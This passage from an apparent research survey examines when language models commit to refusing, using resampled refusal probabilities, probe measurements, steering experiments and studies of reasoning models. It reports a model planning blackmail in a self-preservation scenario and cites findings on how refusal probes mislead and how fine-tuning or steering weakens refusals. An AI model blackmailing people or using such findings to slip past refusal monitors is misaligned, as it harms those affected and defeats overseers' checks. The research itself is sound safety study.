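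Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning at chosen points and sampled 100 final responses from each point, so their refusal rates appear to be stop-now rates. Their thresholds work equally well for $q$, so we can call a state locked if $q$ is at most 0.05 or at least 0.95.

The commitment time, $\tau$, is the earliest step from which $q$ stays in one locked region until the end:

$$\tau = \min\{t : q_u \ge 0.95 \text{ for all } u \ge t,\ \text{ or } q_u \le 0.05 \text{ for all } u \ge t\}$$

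A reversal occurs when $q$ is in one locked region at some step and in the other at a later step. Suppose that $q$ takes the values 0.40, 0.04, 0.35, 0.70, 0.96 and 1 over steps 0 to 5. The outcome locks on compliance at step 1 and has reversed to refusal by step 4, which is also the commitment time. If the values were instead 0.60, 0.97, 0.90, 0.98, 0.99 and 1, the outcome would lock on refusal at step 1, leave the locked region at step 2 without reversing, and reach its commitment time at step 3. If $q$ crosses 0.5 without going from one locked region to the other, only the more likely outcome changes, which is a weaker event than a reversal.

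Researchers can know the commitment time only in retrospect, because it depends on later values of $q$. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses a simpler rule, the first step at which a trial answer matches the final one. In five reasoning models, 41 to 52 percent of the reasoning tokens came after that step. The rule makes more sense for questions with many possible answers than for refusals, because with only two outcomes, a trial answer chosen by coin toss would match the final one at the first step half the time.

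### How far to trust an estimate

With few continuations, an open outcome can easily look locked. If the true $q$ is 0.9, all ten continuations refuse in $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, of trials, so the estimate in those trials is 1.0. The table shows how often an estimate would be at least 0.95.

| True $q$ | With 10 continuations | With 100 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 6% |
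| 0.97 | 74% | 92% |

If all ten of ten samples are refusals, the true $q$ could still be as low as 0.74, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that $q$ is at least 0.95 with the same confidence requires 59 refusals in a row.

Sampling error also makes $q$ appear to change. Suppose that $q$ stays at 0.9 for 30 sentences and researchers generate ten fresh continuations after each. About ten of the estimates will be 1.0 and the rest will be lower, as if the outcome repeatedly became fixed and then uncertain again. An estimate that is too high exaggerates both the rise before it and the fall after it, so a false jump tends to come with a false correction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes this effect in measurements of a model's beliefs, where the same noise enters consecutive changes with opposite signs.

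Chance seldom produces a full reversal, however. Even when $q$ is 0.5, ten continuations are all refusals only about once in 1,000 trials, and all compliant just as rarely. Ten refusals at one point and ten compliant answers at another are therefore good evidence that $q$ changed a lot, unless researchers searched a very large number of points to find the pair.

A model can be uncertain about its next token even when its final answer is settled, so next-token uncertainty can't replace resampling as a test of commitment. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows one long chain of thought about a math problem and estimates the chance of a correct final answer by sampling 16 continuations at each point. The estimates varied between 0.62 and 1.00 in the first 26 percent of the chain, while the model set up a calculation, made mistakes and corrected them, and later settled at 1. Six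 of the ten points that the researchers picked for high next-token uncertainty were in this settled part, where the model was choosing between interchangeable wordings.

### Why $q$ has no predictable trend

From any state, the model's next step can lead to several others, each with its own refusal probability. The present $q$ is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely the model is to take each step:

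$$q_t = \sum_{s'} P(s_{t+1}=s' \mid s_t)\,q(s') = E[q_{t+1} \mid s_t]$$

For example, suppose the next sentence will raise $q$ to 0.95 with probability 0.75, or lower it to 0.35 with probability 0.25. Then $q$ is 0.80 now. The present $q$ already includes any average rise that could be predicted from full knowledge of the state.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Zhou and colleagues prove the property for the chance of a correct final answer, and the same proof works for refusal. The property holds for any fixed way of continuing, whether further reasoning helps or harms the model, but not if someone inserts text or changes the temperature partway through.

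Although $q$ has no predictable trend, it must end at 0 or 1, because the answer either is or is not a refusal. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), a paper on people's beliefs, uses the result that when beliefs have no predictable trend, their expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. For $q$, this means that the squared changes between now and the end add up, on average, to $q(1-q)$. This total is 0.25 if $q$ starts at 0.5, but only 0.0475 if it starts at 0.95. A chain of thought with 1,000 sentences has the same expected movement as one with ten if both start from the same $q$. Ri and colleagues measure how open the outcome is with $4q(1-q)$, which ranges from 0 to 1.

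The same averaging limits reversals. Suppose that $q$ is 0.95, so the chance of compliance is 0.05. Follow many runs from this state, and stop each one when $q$ first falls to 0.05 or below or, if that never happens, when the answer is complete. Averaged over all the runs, the chance of compliance at the stopping points is still 0.05. If $p$ is the share of runs in which $q$ fell that far, those runs alone contribute at least $0.95p$ to the average. Therefore

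$$0.95\,p \le 0.05, \qquad p \le \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 5.3\%$$

The share of runs that reverse also has a minimum, because 5 percent of runs from $q = 0.95$ end in compliance, where $q$ is 0. In each of these, $q$ must fall to 0.05 or below by the last step. For any model, then, between 5.0 and 5.3 percent of runs from $q = 0.95$ reverse. From $q = 0.99$, the range is 1.0 to 1.1 percent. If $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, it can never change.

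Late reversals from a locked state must therefore be rare, so their rarity is not evidence that the model is rigid. One model might reconsider the request at every sentence, while another ignores its reasoning and draws the outcome at random when the answer begins. From $q = 0.95$, both would reverse about 5 percent of the time. They would differ in when they reverse, since the second does so only at the start of the answer, and they may also differ in how $q$ changes when someone supplies new information.

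If researchers observe clearly more reversals than this, either they have overestimated how close $q$ was to 0 or 1, or something other than the model's own sampling has affected the outcome. They are likely to overestimate this if they select states because ten out of ten continuations agreed. A fairer method is to use one set of continuations to choose the states and a new set to measure $q$.

Other quantities can have trends, but these do not imply a trend in $q$. Zhou and colleagues examined 379 points at which a model would have given the correct answer if stopped. Letting it continue lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, although at most of the points accuracy did not fall. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's initial beliefs predict how those beliefs will change, which they would not in a perfectly rational reasoner. A probe's errors can also make its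 reading drift.

### When nothing is random

Many experiments use greedy decoding, in which the sampler always takes the most probable token. Masked diffusion models can be deterministic too, if the sampler takes the most probable token at each position and accepts the predictions with the highest confidence. The same prompt then always produces the same answer, so $q$ is 0 or 1 from the start. By the definitions above, the model commits at step 0 and never reverses. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call greedy continuations tautological because restarting from any point reproduces the rest of the original text.

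In the toy example of a masked model, the top prediction for one word switched from "can" to "cannot". If the sampler was deterministic, $q$ was 1 both before and after that switch. The switch is still a real event in the computation, but detecting it requires a measure other than $q$.

Commitment can be defined as the point at which an observer could predict the outcome without running the model to the end. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple tasks, such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token, they used the model's own probabilities to calculate the odds of "yes" against "no" if the verdict came next. They dated commitment to the first token at which the eventual verdict led by odds of at least 7.4 to 1, provided it never lost the lead afterward. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before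 the verdict, depending on the task. A replication with stricter rules for reading the verdict found a shorter gap.

Researchers can also measure commitment by intervening, and finding the latest step at which forcing a token or steering along the refusal direction still changes the outcome. They must keep the strength of the intervention constant, because a stronger one may work at a later step. This measure may also disagree with one based on prediction. When Zhang and colleagues steered their model's activations, its preference between "yes" and "no" shifted a little, but its final answers did not reliably change.

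Researchers could also switch to random sampling partway through a greedy answer. This gives values of $q$ between 0 and 1 again, but for a different procedure from the one that wrote the text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely branch instead of sampling branches in proportion to their probability, so the no-trend rule no longer applies from step to step, and $q$ may rise steadily.

### Whether a reversal is a change of mind

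A reversal in $q$ can happen without reconsideration. The sampler may draw an unlikely word, and the model may then write a continuation that fits it. In the moving-dot experiments, people reversed because of evidence that their brains had not yet processed when they first chose. A model answering a single request usually receives nothing new from outside while it writes. But it can write something that serves as a reason, such as a guess about the user's purpose or a rule it had not yet mentioned.

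A stricter definition of changing one's mind would require that such a reason caused the reversal. The written reasoning alone cannot show this. Macar and colleagues tested stated reasons by regenerating a sentence until its content no longer appeared there or later in the reasoning, then comparing outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision, although a reader might take them for the motive. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

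A conclusion can also change while the reasoning stays much the same. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares pairs of responses to the same question. When the two conclusions were opposite, the reasoning was 96 percent as similar as in pairs that agreed. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o showed a statistically significant drop in similarity.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports a sharper split between reasoning and answer in models pressured to abandon a correct answer. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning still reached the correct one in 50 to 55 percent of cases on three sets of questions, and in 32 percent on math word problems, where the answer is the last step of the calculation. When the reasoning still reached the correct answer, it contained no corresponding reason for the switch.

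Some reversals look more like corrections. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in their activations instead of in words. When these models dropped a leading answer, the dropped answer was the wrong option closest in meaning far more often than chance would predict, and the replacement was correct 52 percent of the time. This is consistent with a model recovering from a superficial first match, but a pattern across many questions can't establish the cause of any one change.

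For a refusal, the stricter test would be to find a reversal by resampling, remove the consideration just before it, keep that consideration from reappearing, and see whether the reversal still occurs. If it doesn't, there is good reason to call the original reversal a change of mind. This test is harder to apply to a diffusion model that answers without written reasoning, because a short refusal may contain no consideration to remove.

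## What a probe reading does and does not show

Estimating $q$ takes a lot of compute, because the model has to finish its answer many times from every point of interest. A trained probe needs only the activations from a single run, which is why much of the evidence on when models decide to refuse comes from probes. A high probe score early in a run may reflect an early decision, but it can also arise in at least four other ways.

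### Building a refusal probe

Researchers start by running the model on a set of prompts and labeling each final answer. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used two language models to sort answers into refusals, deflections (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. The two models agreed on whether an answer complied in 93 to 99 percent of cases, depending on how the answering model had been trained. Researchers train many safety probes without labeling answers, using only labels for whether each prompt is harmful, so these probes learn to detect harm regardless of how the model responds.

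The next choice is where to read the activations. In an autoregressive model, this means choosing a token position and a layer, and in a diffusion model also a denoising step. Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, ran LLaDA and Dream for 128 steps and saved the activations at seven steps, including the first and last. They divided the answer into four equal regions, averaged the activations within each, and trained a separate probe for every combination of step, layer and region.

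The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which turns the activations $h$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that the score is high for activations from runs that ended in refusal and low for the rest.

All the activations from one prompt must go in the same set, either training or test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that activations from one chain of thought are strongly correlated, so training a probe on some of them inflates its test accuracy on the others.

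### AUROC and balanced accuracy

Suppose the test set has ten answers, two of them refusals, and the probe gives these scores:

| Final answer | Scores |
|---|---|
| Refused | 0.9, 0.4 |
| Complied | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

AUROC, often shortened to AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant answer, with ties counting as half. The refusal scores higher in all but one of the $2 \times 8 = 16$ pairs here, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

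Measuring accuracy requires a threshold. If the probe predicts refusal above 0.5, it classifies eight of the ten answers correctly, but so does a rule that always predicts compliance. Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two by averaging the accuracy on refusals and the accuracy on compliant answers. The probe correctly identifies one of two refusals and seven of eight compliant answers, so its balanced accuracy is $(0.5 + 0.875)/2$, or 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the rule that always predicts compliance.

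Halving every score keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.94, but no score is then above 0.5 and balanced accuracy falls to 0.5. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged.

Reporting the best of many probes inflates the result. When Chiu and Liu shuffled the labels, so that there was nothing to learn, the best AUROC across layers and regions was still 0.53 to 0.58. Their real probes reached 0.65 to 0.88. When they chose the layer and region using only training data, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 on average.

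### Harmfulness or the decision

Safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe that detects harm will also predict refusals well. To tell whether a probe detects harm or refusal, researchers need harmful requests that the model sometimes answers.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the training examples are ordinary and harmless. Cao and colleagues trained harm probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version (AUROC of at least 0.9987), including one that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests.

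The probe gave a different result at the last token before the answer, which belongs to the chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's message. In the versions whose refusals had weakened, the probe kept a median of 38 percent of its original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87 percent in the others. Among harmful requests alone, its score distinguished those the model refused from those it answered, with a median AUROC between 0.70 and 0.96 depending on the model. A reading at this token therefore tracks the model's decision more closely, although Cao and colleagues did not test whether the change there causes the model to comply.

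Steering experiments also distinguish a model's judgment of harm from its refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, steering along a harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of harm.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) examined how a harm signal becomes a refusal in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They asked why such models often answer a request in one language that they would refuse in another. The direction that represents harm in the middle layers was nearly the same in all six languages tested, so detection was not the problem. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to that direction at every layer.

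They added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the network, then estimated from each later layer how probable a refusal token had become.

| Layer | Change in the log probability of a refusal token |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

At layer 10, the refusal token became about 5.5 times as probable, but the increase had disappeared by the output. Kompella and Mahajan then added the same direction at every generated token. The model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4 percent of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13 percent of the harmful cases.

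The two tests are not fully comparable, because the first measures the probability of a token within one pass and the second counts complete answers. The second is also a larger intervention overall, since it adds the direction repeatedly. The generation result comes from only one model, because the other model studied does not reason before answering. Even so, Sarvam-30B can detect harm and still comply, so a high reading on a harm probe does not show when the model commits to refusing.

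### Prompts that differ from the start

Some prompts closely resemble the requests a model learned to refuse, while others are borderline. A probe can score well by telling the two kinds apart, without detecting anything about how a particular run will end.

For a given prompt, an autoregressive model's activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run. A probe applied there therefore gives the same score to runs that end in refusal and runs that end in compliance. The same is true of the first pass of a masked diffusion model, which always starts from the same masked tokens. At best, the probe can estimate $q_0$, the probability of refusal before the model has generated any text.

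*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that applies directly to refusals. A model attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 within either task. If the outcome were refusal instead of failure, the two prompts would have refusal probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The model could still refuse or comply on either prompt, yet the AUROC of 0.90 could easily be mistaken for evidence that it had already decided.

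The remedy is to sample several answers to each prompt and compare refusals only with compliant answers to the same prompt. This can change the score substantially. In one of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, a predictor based only on how often each model failed each task scored 0.945 overall but 0.5 within tasks.

Chiu and Liu found the same problem in diffusion models. Their probes predicted whether an answer would be correct, not whether the model would refuse, on tasks in structured data, math, code and science. At step 0, when the whole answer was still blank, the AUROC was already between 0.61 and 0.80. They then trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, to predict from the same prompts whether the diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, would succeed. The Qwen probe did about as well on most tasks, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.76. Qwen's activations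 contain no trace of the diffusion models' computations, so most of the early signal must come from the prompts. On structured data, they also started each answer five times with different random seeds and used the diffusion model's probe at step 1 to choose which attempt to finish. This did not improve accuracy.

By the last steps, the AUROC had risen by about 0.08 to 0.11 on the math, code and science tasks. The main analysis used one run per prompt, so the increase could partly reflect better detection of each prompt's difficulty. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, ruled out this explanation by comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same programming problem. In six diffusion models, the best AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82. Diffusion models' activations can therefore contain information about a particular run, but the study does not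 establish at which step that information appears.

### Surface words

A probe may also respond to vocabulary and phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were over 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 percent. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, the probes recognized only 8 to 37 percent of these prompts as harmless. When they also rephrased the innocent prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 percent on the two collections they report, so the probes had learned how malicious prompts are usually worded.

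Results are better when the test makes wording less useful. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes on four models using safe and unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from other sources, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Even a probe that transfers well may not be detecting harm itself. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a way to make probes transfer better, but does not claim that they detect actual harmfulness.

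These studies concern harm, but researchers can make the same comparison for refusals by training a text classifier on the same refusal labels as the probe and checking whether the probe does better. Partway through an answer, the classifier must also be given what the model has written so far. Otherwise, the probe could do better just by detecting a phrase like "I can't" that is already in the text.

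### How far generation has gone

Refusals are often shorter than full answers. If a model typically refuses in 30 tokens and complies in 300, nearly all activations after token 30 come from compliant runs. A probe trained on activations from every position could then predict the outcome using only the information they carry about position.

Diffusion models do represent this kind of progress. LLaDA and Dream receive no step number, but in *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) used small neural networks as probes and could estimate, from the activations at a single position, the share of the answer already filled in. The probes explained more than half of the variance at every layer of LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA, and results for Dream were similar. Both blank and filled positions carried the information.

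Rulli and colleagues also tested whether the models use information about the stage of generation. They averaged the activations at each stage, then shifted a late layer's activations by subtracting the average for the current stage and adding the average for another. Shifting toward a later stage made the model's predictions more confident, and shifting toward an earlier stage made them less confident. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect. A refusal probe that picks up this stage information could therefore give more extreme scores as generation proceeds, even if the likely outcome stays the same.

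Reasoning models present a similar risk. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can estimate how far a model is through its chain of thought, though less well in long chains.

Training a separate probe at each step removes the most obvious form of this problem, but a probe can still predict how long the answer will be. In six of eight comparisons, Chiu and Liu could predict whether an output would be longer than average more accurately than whether it would be correct. When they matched correct and incorrect outputs for length, the AUROC for correctness fell by at most 0.09. A refusal probe needs the same check, and its AUROC may well fall further.

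### Why a falling score is not yet a falling $q$

Suppose a probe's score drops from 0.9 to 0.6 during a chain of thought. Researchers can interpret this as a fall in $q$ only if they know the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of runs scored 0.9 end in refusal, and about 60 percent of runs scored 0.6 do. AUROC cannot establish calibration, as the example with halved scores shows.

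Researchers often give refusals and compliant answers equal total weight when training a probe, and this distorts the scores if one outcome is much rarer. If 20 percent of runs end in refusal, equal weighting multiplies the predicted odds of refusal by four, so a state with a true $q$ of 0.5 gets a score of about 0.8.

Scores can also shift when the context changes. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in one collection but only 19 to 34 percent in another. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors lowered one type of probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points at a fixed rate of false alarms, although the requests had the same intent. Activations near the end of a chain of thought also differ from those at its start, so a probe trained at one position may give lower scores at another for every run, including those that will end in refusal.

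Some methods could hide a reversal. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), for example, tracks a model's likely behavior with a running maximum over the chain of thought, so a strong early signal can keep affecting the reading after it has disappeared from the activations.

Because $q$ has no predictable trend, researchers can test a probe for drift. Over many randomly sampled runs from the same prompts, the average $q$ at every step equals the share of runs that end in refusal. If 80 percent of runs refuse but the average probe score falls from 0.8 at the start of the reasoning to 0.5 at the end, the probe has drifted, because the average $q$ cannot have fallen. This is a reason to be cautious about the drop in probe scores that can occur near the end of the reasoning. A flat average does not show calibration, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. *Proper Scoring Rules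 for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that the usual measures that reduce a whole run to one number do not properly test the forecast at every point, so researchers also have to compare scores with outcomes at each step.

### Evidence for a claim about timing

A probe can help find the right moment to examine when testing the claim that a model commits to refusing by the middle of its reasoning. The probe should distinguish refusals from compliant answers to the same prompt, do better than a classifier that reads the text, and work on new prompts. If every run from a prompt ends the same way, there are no opposite outcomes to compare, and the claim has to be tested by resampling. This often matters for probes that predict refusal before a reasoning model writes its first token.

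Resampling continuations from the middle of the reasoning and from several earlier points then tests whether the outcome is fixed. If $q$ is already 0.97 at the end of the prompt, the model committed before the middle of the reasoning. If $q$ is 0.6 at the end of the prompt and stays above 0.95 from the middle onward, the claim about timing is well supported.

To test whether the outcome has also become resistant to change, researchers can steer against refusal with the same strength before and after the proposed moment of commitment, and compare the effect with that of a random direction. If the model commits at that moment, steering should change the outcome before it but not after. Researchers should also check that the change in activations lasts through the network both times, because a failed intervention does not always mean that a decision is firm. When Rulli and colleagues altered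 the progress signal at layer 6, later layers corrected most of the change.

Steering along the direction a probe finds may also fail to produce the outcome the probe predicts. Miglani and colleagues' probe predicted whether code would pass its tests, but steering toward the "pass" side lowered the success rate from 43.3 to 38.8 percent. In Sarvam-30B, steering along the direction that best separated refusals from compliant answers did not reliably change the outcome, whereas steering along the harm direction did.

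Researchers can also combine the methods by changing the probe's labels. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes resampling a model's runs once to create training data, then training a forecaster to estimate the resampling statistics from a single run. For refusals, the label would be the measured $q$ at each step instead of one final outcome. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* bases its labels on whether copying an activation into another run leads the model to the correct answer. A refusal probe trained either way would be closer to measuring commitment, though researchers would still have to check it against new samples at every step where they use it.

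## Whether reasoning models decide before they reason

Two studies of reasoning models seem to conflict. Ri and colleagues could predict whether a model would refuse from its activations at the first token of its reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a model could refuse or comply with the same request depending on which chain of thought it happened to write. Both groups tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

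### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They used 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. They avoided standard collections of harmful prompts in which the more cautious models refuse almost everything. Each model answered each prompt once.

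The researchers then trained a linear probe on the activations at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Within the harmful and harmless sets separately, its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 and its balanced accuracy was 0.76 to 0.88, depending on the model. On both sets combined, the AUROC was 0.90 to 0.97, probably because the probe could also use the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

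As a control, they trained a classifier on only the text of the first token. Its AUROC on the combined prompts was only 0.50 to 0.60, so the probe was using more than the identity of that word. But a probe could easily outperform this control if models begin their reasoning in much the same way whatever they go on to do. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to harmful requests from two DeepSeek models and found that the vast majority opened with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. A classifier given the whole prompt would have been a harder test.

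Ri and colleagues also placed probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in the prompt. The probes predicted the outcome poorly through most of the request and much better at the last few positions. Some improvement is expected, because at earlier positions the model has not yet read the whole request. The better predictions at the end mean that much of the information about the outcome is available before the model writes anything, although a probe at that point can at best estimate $q_0$, the refusal probability before reasoning begins.

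A probe can do this well even if many outcomes are still open. Suppose that a model always refuses 30 of 100 prompts, always complies with another 30, and is equally likely to do either on the remaining 40. If it answers each prompt once and refuses half of those 40, a probe that estimated every prompt's refusal probability exactly would have an AUROC of 0.92 and a balanced accuracy of 0.80, both within the ranges that Ri and colleagues report. A real probe also makes errors, so the true share of open prompts may well be smaller than 40 percent. But the probe results alone cannot show that a model has already committed to refusing or complying on nearly every request.

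Part of the early signal could also be a judgment of harm, even though Ri and colleagues trained their probe on outcomes. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examines a medical model using verbal descriptions of its internal state. Safety concerns appeared while the model read 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, and none of 20 harmless ones. An intention to refuse appeared at that stage in only 5 of the 14, but in all 14 once the model began to answer. In six other cases, the same concerns appeared and the model then complied. These numbers are small.

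After the first token, activations at a single position became less useful for distinguishing refusals from compliant answers, then more useful again near the end of the reasoning. Activations at a token in the middle of a sentence may mostly concern the next few words, while the model can still draw on all the earlier text, so this dip does not mean that the model reversed a decision.

### How much the rest of the reasoning changes

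To test whether later reasoning matters, Ri and colleagues wrote eight chains of thought for each prompt with the same model. They cut each chain at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If $q_{m,B}$ is the share of refusals after cutting chain $m$ at fraction $B$, their measure is

$$\text{continuation variance}(B) = E_m\left[4q_{m,B}(1-q_{m,B})\right]$$

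This measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If every answer were a coin toss, its expected value would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses rarely split evenly. In all four models, the measured value was already below 0.2 after 20 percent of the reasoning, and it then fell further.

The low average shows that most chains had little uncertainty left, but a minority could still have been undecided. If one chain in five had an even chance of ending in refusal and each of the other four had a fixed outcome, the continuation variance would be 0.175, about the same as if every chain had a refusal probability of 0.05 or 0.95.

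Continuation variance also compares only answers from the same cut. If a chain always led to compliance when cut at 20 percent and always to refusal when complete, it would score 0 at both points. Refusal rates did change as the reasoning went on. When more of the chain was used, most of the models complied more often with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often. Forcing a model to continue past its usual stopping point made little further difference.

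The researchers then compared answers with reasoning switched on and off. For each prompt, they sampled 32 answers in each mode and recorded whether most were refusals. The majority outcome was the same in both modes for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. Reasoning did not make any of the models consistently better on both harmful and harmless prompts. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B was more likely to refuse, and the other three models were more likely to comply.

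Reasoning therefore shifted the models' general willingness to help more than it improved their ability to tell which requests to refuse. For some combinations of model and prompt set, however, it changed the majority outcome on up to 30 percent of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with models always deciding before they reason. An unchanged outcome is also weak evidence about when a model decided, since it may reason its way to the same conclusion it would have reached without reasoning.

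### When the reasoning changes its stance

A chain of thought may lean toward refusal, then toward compliance, then back toward refusal. Ri and colleagues tested whether these swings matter, using 500 prompts with four chains each. Three language models labeled each sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral, and the researchers used the majority label. All three models agreed on 64 percent of sentences in a sample of chains, so the labels are somewhat rough.

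For each swing, the researchers cut the chain after the last sentence with the old stance and again after the last sentence with the new one. They sampled 100 final answers from each cut and calculated

$$\Delta = s\,(q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}})$$

where $q$ is the share of refusals and $s$ is $+1$ for a swing toward refusal and $-1$ for a swing toward compliance. A positive $\Delta$ means that the answers moved in the direction the text suggests.

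Between 15 and 34 percent of chains contained at least one swing, depending on the model. Of these swings, 71 to 92 percent had no statistically significant effect on the answer, and about three-quarters began when the outcome was already locked. Swings that did have an effect moved the answer in the direction a reader would expect 87 to 98 percent of the time.

| Model | Swings per chain | Swings with a significant effect per chain | Share of swings with an effect |
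|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

GPT-OSS-20B changed its stance least often, but a larger share of its swings were effective than in any other model. Effective swings were most frequent in Olmo-3-7B-Think, at only about one for every five chains.

Some of this follows from the definition of locking, because few runs can go from near-certain compliance to refusal or the reverse. The more informative finding is that models keep writing arguments on both sides after the outcome is settled, so a reader could easily think the decision was still open. The test covers only swings, but most chains contained none, and a chain can also affect the answer by arguing consistently for one side.

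Even a predictable outcome can be easy to change. Ri and colleagues tested three published safety methods that insert reminders into the reasoning. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, the methods reduced compliance with harmful prompts from 71 percent to 31–38 percent, but also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 21 percent to 44–49 percent. The effects were weaker in the other models, and one method had almost no effect in Qwen3-8B.

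*First Token Matters* reports an even smaller intervention, forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word. This reduced unsafe answers from 37 to 4 percent in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and from 49 to 20 percent in a similar model based on Qwen. A probe might predict many of these outcomes at the end of the prompt, but changing the next token can still change them.

### Holding the chain of thought fixed

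Two runs of an autoregressive model on the same prompt differ only in the randomly sampled words. If one run ends in refusal and the other in compliance, the cause must be in those words. Yamaguchi and colleagues investigated whether the cause lies in the reasoning or in the answer that follows.

They studied GPT-OSS-20B and three distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one's outputs). Their main collection had 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and they added 500 borderline prompts for this test. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. An evaluator scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

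The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores across all 25 answers to a prompt and across the five answers that shared a chain. If the chain had no influence, answers from the same chain would vary about as much as answers from different chains.

| Model | Average spread across all answers to a prompt | Average spread across answers from the same chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
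| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread was smaller in every model when the chain stayed the same, but some of the reduction is an effect of averaging. Suppose 24 of a prompt's 25 answers are refusals and one, by chance, is compliant. The standard deviation is 0.20 across all the answers but averages only 0.08 within chains, because four of the five chains show no variation. The modest reduction in Qwen3-8B is therefore not strong evidence by itself. Averaging cannot explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, where almost no uncertainty remained once the reasoning was complete.

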